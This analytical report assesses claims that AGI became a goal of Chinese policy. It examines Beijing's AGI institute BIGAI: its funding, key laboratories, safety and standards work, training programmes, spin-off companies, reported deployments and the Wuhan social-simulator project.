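Johnson argues that AGI has moved from a distant hope to an explicit goal of Chinese policy. Many Western observers think China's government mainly wants to spread practical AI through the economy, but Johnson holds that the Party pursues practical uses and frontier research together, because practical uses bring growth and legitimacy and frontier research brings control over the technology. Johnson traces the shift to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI models and theory as a research topic, and to Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers. The city of Beijing then took the lead, helping to found BIGAI in 2020 and issuing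 Measures in 2023 that Johnson considers the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general AI competitions later that year, and Shanghai launched its own programme in 2025. By August 2025, Johnson argues, the State Council's "AI+" policy had made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernization.

Beijing backed the founding of BIGAI, an institute devoted to AGI, two years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. This is good evidence that officials cared about more than applications.

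The later steps are weaker because they rely on reading 通用 ("general") as a reference to AGI. At a meeting in June 2025, for example, the industry ministry called for coordinated planning of general and industry-specific large models. "General" here most naturally means "general-purpose", as opposed to "industry-specific", but Johnson takes the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. Johnson also quotes the 2017 plan as referring to "data-driven" general AI, so if the plan did endorse AGI, it endorsed the data-driven approach that Zhu opposes.

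BIGAI's role in Johnson's argument is also small. Johnson initially presents it as the institutional foundation for the 2023 Measures, but shows only that BIGAI came first, not that it shaped the policy. For BIGAI's mission, Johnson cites Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu also heads. In discussing 2025, Johnson describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies as the organisations pursuing AGI.

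Johnson quotes no official who calls BIGAI a flagship. The nearest equivalent in the local press is Lei and Zhang's phrase "core strategic scientific and technological force" (核心战略科技力量), which they apply to all four institutions together. In its brochure, BIGAI describes itself more modestly as "an important force" (一支重要力量) in building Beijing's international science and technology centre.

The label is defensible if it means only that BIGAI is the city's institute specialising in AGI, as Lei and Zhang describe it. As a claim about rank, it goes further than anything officials have said. City leaders have shown off BIGAI's best-known creation, but the mayor's conference appearance and the story of a decisive bet on computing power both involve BAAI.

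## What the institutional record shows of BIGAI's role

Most public information about BIGAI's laboratories, training programmes and companies comes from the institute's own 2026 brochure. Government and university records confirm a few of the main items but contain very little about money.

### Funding

The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission sets up, manages and serves the city's new-type research institutions, so BIGAI's city funding would most likely pass through its budget. The commission's *2026 年度部门预算信息公开* puts planned spending for 2026 at 10.34 billion yuan, 8.9% more than the initial budget for 2025. The commission lists greater support for new-type institutions among the reasons for the increase, along with more money for the city's natural science fund and new schemes for technology transfer and drug manufacturing. It does not say how much of the increase goes to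 each, and the explanatory text gives no sum for BIGAI.

The Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee shares offices with the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and has a smaller budget. The committee's 2023 budget, *2023年财政预算信息公开*, totals about 2.0 billion yuan. The Commission's 2025 final accounts, *2025 年度部门决算（公开）*, which appear to cover the same committee, total about 1.9 billion yuan. Neither document mentions BIGAI.

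It is therefore hard to find out how much the city pays BIGAI. If the city has published a figure, it is probably in the project tables attached to these budgets. An undated list from the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, apparently from when companies were still developing 4G, provides a precedent by including 50 million yuan for running the National Institute of Biological Sciences.

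The Commission also pays for individual research projects. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2025年度“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项拟立项课题公示清单* names the recipients but not the amounts. The embodied-robot projects at the top of the list involve Tsinghua, Peking and Beihang universities and several robot companies. Without comparable figures for BIGAI and BAAI, outsiders cannot tell which one the city spends more on.

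### Between the universities and industry

BIGAI's brochure describes its place between universities and industry. Each professor's group explores freely within a shared programme, and university centres and key laboratories bring together groups with common or complementary interests. BIGAI turns their results into platforms, including an operating system for agents (TongOS), a programming language (TongPL) and simulated environments where agents can train and engineers can test robots (TongSim and TongVerse). Its joint laboratories with leading companies then apply the results to national tasks the companies have taken on.

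BIGAI calls this arrangement a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The Commission uses the same phrase in its list of duties to describe concentrating effort on key technologies. BIGAI therefore presents itself as part of a national effort as well as a city one.

The division makes sense, because a professor's group can write a good paper on robot vision but has little reason to maintain an operating system for ten years. But the stages overlap, since Zhu works on both sides and the students who do the "free exploration" are often interns at BIGAI. The number of groups without these ties that use BIGAI's platforms would be a better test of its role.

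### The national laboratory and the embodied AI laboratory

BIGAI lists one national key laboratory and two Beijing key laboratories. Official approval notices for the three are hard to find, but university pages support two of the entries. Peking University's page *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the national laboratory, and Tsinghua University's list of government-approved bodies in its information school, *信息学院政府批建机构名单*, includes the Beijing key laboratory for embodied intelligence.

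| Laboratory | Approved by | Partners | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-media general AI (national) | Ministry of Science and Technology | BIGAI and Peking University | 2023, according to BIGAI | BIGAI's account, partly supported by Peking University |
| Embodied intelligence systems (Beijing) | City of Beijing | Tsinghua's automation department and BIGAI | Unclear | BIGAI's account, partly supported by Tsinghua |
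| AI safety and standards (Beijing) | City of Beijing | Three institutions, presumably including BIGAI | Unclear | BIGAI's account only |

Zhu directs the national laboratory, which has the same goal as BIGAI. "Cross-media" refers to combining vision, sound and language. Peking University lists the laboratory's tasks as unified theory, cognitive architecture, large task platforms, and operating systems and programming languages for AGI, which is close to BIGAI's whole research programme. The university's page is dated 23 December 2022, slightly before the year BIGAI gives for the launch. Preparations may have begun before the formal launch, or the university may have revised an older page.

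The ministry's approval is probably the strongest institutional endorsement BIGAI has received, but it came from the central government. National key laboratory status is also not especially rare, since Tsinghua's information school alone has two such laboratories.

The laboratory's output is also broader than Zhu's criticism of large models might suggest. It studies these models, often to measure what they cannot do. Peking University's list of the laboratory's 2024 results includes ValueBench, which tests the values that large language models express, and LooGLE, a benchmark on which several models scored below 40% when they had to connect distant parts of a long text. Another project, PhyScene, generates 3D scenes for training embodied agents.

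The embodied intelligence laboratory studies how robots plan, keep their movements stable and cooperate with each other. BIGAI contributes a robot "brain" that it develops together with the robot's body. The results it reports are mostly control engineering, such as controllers with 80% fewer parameters that issue more than 1,000 commands a second, and collision avoidance for groups of ten or more robots. Little of this depends on an agent having its own values, so it would fit the city's 2025 plan for embodied AI just as well if BIGAI's theory turned out to be wrong.

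Tsinghua lists four Beijing key laboratories in this school, and another of the four works on large cognitive models. The city was evidently willing to give both approaches the same status.

The status also brings obligations. In draft rules from March 2026 (*北京市重点实验室认定与管理办法*), the city wants a small, selective group of key laboratories that serve its high-end industries, work towards staged goals and get their results used in Beijing. It plans to reorganise the existing laboratories and merge or close some of them.

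### Safety and standards

The AI safety and standards laboratory is BIGAI's clearest link to the regulation of AI. Its programme follows a system from its inner workings to its conduct in the world:

- At the front end, researchers model values. They look for ways to build an agent whose behaviour follows from causes and values that people can inspect.
- In the middle, they work on alignment, so that what a system writes, the opinions it expresses and the decisions it makes agree with human values. They also plan "superalignment" methods that combine outside supervision with mechanisms inside the system.
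- At the far end, they study how the law should regulate the behaviour of humanoid and other robots.

The front end applies BIGAI's theory to safety by building values in from the start. This would have an advantage over correcting a trained model afterwards if BIGAI could specify the right values and check that an agent had them. If it got them wrong, an agent that sets its own tasks could do more damage than a chatbot that waits for instructions. The work on alignment and robot law does not depend on Zhu's theory and would also be useful for other companies' systems.

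BIGAI reports that the laboratory provided expert opinions on five pieces of national regulation: the draft AI law led by the science ministry, the separate rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media) and generative AI services, and the trial measures for ethics review. It also claims credit for one of China's first group standards (voluntary standards issued by associations) on the legality of training data for large models.

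These claims are plausible, but they do not show how much influence the laboratory had. Chinese ministries consult many experts, and BIGAI does not identify any provision that its experts wrote. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, so individual members may have given some of the advice before the laboratory existed. All five are national rules, so they are poor evidence of a role in city policy.

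Its other security work is also national. BIGAI says the laboratory was a core participant in the Ministry of Public Security's 2024 cyber-defence exercise, where it used a platform that attacks large models to expose their weaknesses. It also has a cooperation agreement with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The laboratory's stated ambitions include representing China in international rule-making, advising national regulators and serving Beijing's industry.

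The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a more general task than BIGAI's laboratory, which starts from a particular theory of how to build safe agents. According to Liu Chao Lab, the institute connects safety research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight, studies long-term risks, and shares Beijing's experience with other provinces. It works with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, several universities and companies such as RealAI.

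Their ties to the city reflect this difference. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance answers to the industry department, while BIGAI is closest to the Science and Technology Commission. Their work still overlaps, since both study governance and cooperate with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

Beijing has another key laboratory for AI safety besides BIGAI's. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, together with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, according to the Liu Chao Lab's announcement *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The city presented it at the Zhongguancun Forum as part of a "matrix" of organisations for AI safety governance. The Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile* gives the laboratory's focus as overseeing frontier models and future superintelligence, and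 most frontier models today are large models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the city also opened a centre for testing data and AI security. Beijing's officials would therefore have several places to go before BIGAI if they wanted an independent check on a large model.

Work on standards is similarly divided. BIGAI describes its TongTest as the world's first rating standard for general AI, and published a book on it in 2024. Its brochure calls TongTest a reference for research, a much more modest role than a standard that developers must meet. A separate AI standardisation institute opened in August 2024 in Beijing E-Town, a development area outside Haidian, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *China’s First AI Standardization Research Institute Established in Beijing E-Town* (2024). A senior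 official from the city's standardisation committee attended the opening.

### Training

Independent sources document BIGAI's training work better than most of its other activities. In *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* (2021), Peking University announced that it and Tsinghua had set up experimental undergraduate classes in general AI, known as the Tong classes (通班), with Zhu in charge of both. Peking University's class began that spring in Yuanpei College, its liberal arts college, while Tsinghua's automation department was still recruiting. Peking University emphasises mathematics and links with the humanities, and Tsinghua emphasises control theory and engineering. The universities award the degrees, and BIGAI provides research placements and equipment.

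The joint doctoral programme (通计划) began in 2023 with Ministry of Education support, according to BIGAI. Each student has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI, and takes a topic from BIGAI's research plans or a joint project. Participants include students from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. The programme's stated aim is to overcome the limits of AI based on big data, so it trains researchers for Zhu's approach at universities he does not run.

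BIGAI says that its training base was among the first demonstration projects in Beijing's plan to become a centre for highly skilled people, and that the city chose it as a model case for training digital specialists. The city's civil affairs bureau also approved a Beijing General AI Society, a membership body for researchers and companies, which BIGAI promotes in the same brochure. BIGAI may be hardest to replace in training, since a large-model company can hire graduates but has little reason to teach undergraduates.

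### Companies and deployments

The brochure's description of six ventures reads like an appeal to investors. DMAI (暗物智能), which builds and runs computing centres, has raised more than one billion yuan. 德塔智能, which makes "brains" for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan and values itself at 1.5 billion yuan before its next investment. A chip venture has raised nearly 100 million yuan and promises the first processor made for AGI. Two smaller companies work on robots' faces and sense of touch. The sixth venture is a platform for one-person businesses, which draws on a Chongqing city model. BIGAI does not say how much of each venture it owns.

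The computing-centre business seems inconsistent with Zhu's warning about wasteful computing centres, although DMAI says it plans around customers' needs. BIGAI may also need such businesses to fund research that is far from producing a product.

According to BIGAI, its agents are in use in more than 20 industries. It gives these ten examples:

| User or place | Effect that BIGAI reports |
|---|---|
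| Peking University People's Hospital, Tongzhou campus | 95% accuracy in health monitoring and alerts |
| More than 100 schools | Lesson preparation 40% more efficient |
| China Science and Technology Museum | First place in a selection of exhibits |
| China Southern Power Grid | Staff 71.4% more productive |
| Yishan Energy, Fujian | Hands-free answers to workers' technical questions |
| Six aluminium processors | Over 90% accuracy in detecting leaks by sound |
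| China Telecom | AI learning service for over 1.48 million users |
| Hangzhou, Ningbo and other places | Emergency meetings convened within 30 seconds |
| Taikai industrial park, Shandong | About 13% more power supplied locally |
| China Tower | Handling of alerts improved by 50% |

These figures come without baselines or outside evaluation. An accuracy of 95% for health alerts, for example, means little without the number of false alarms. Peking University's news list records the signing of a joint AI training and innovation platform with China Tower in January 2026. This supports the claim of a relationship with China Tower, but not the 50% figure. Only the hospital and the museum in the table are identifiable sites in Beijing.

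### Wuhan

The social simulator is the most ambitious project from BIGAI's circle, and its test bed is Wuhan, 715 miles from Beijing. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two AGI projects in the city's East Lake high-tech zone. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced the first in 2021, to bring AI into local industry and research. Peking University leads the second through an institute it opened there in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist.

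In the simulator, software agents representing people interact in a 3D model of a society, so that officials can test a policy before adopting it. Zhu said in October 2024 that it would combine data on individuals, groups and public services to provide early warnings, and that it could help manage very large cities, including by monitoring population flows. At a forum in Zhongguancun in March 2025, Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, described a virtual society of millions of people. BIGAI's staff are therefore involved in the technology, even though the Wuhan institute belongs to Peking University.

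Hannas and colleagues treat BIGAI and the two Beijing universities as one bloc and expect the Wuhan system to spread across China. They point out that China often tests technology in one place first, and that Tsinghua researchers published a similar simulator in 2025. They also worry about surveillance, although Zhu plays down any connection to existing "city brain" systems. Their evidence for state backing is weaker. They cite a 2025 guide in which the National Natural Science Foundation invites research on realistic simulations with many agents. The passage they quote does not mention Wuhan, BIGAI or Zhu, so it shows that the foundation wanted such research but not that it paid for this simulator.

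Even with these reservations, the Wuhan project makes it hard to describe BIGAI's role as purely municipal. The city of Beijing helped create the institute, but Zhu's ideas for governing large cities had their main trial in Wuhan, through a university that answers to the central government. Beijing's leaders may not mind, since the 2023–2025 Plan was meant to make the capital a source of AI innovation and they could count Wuhan's use of Zhu's ideas as a success. That would be harder under the draft rules for key laboratories, under which results are expected to be used in Beijing itself.
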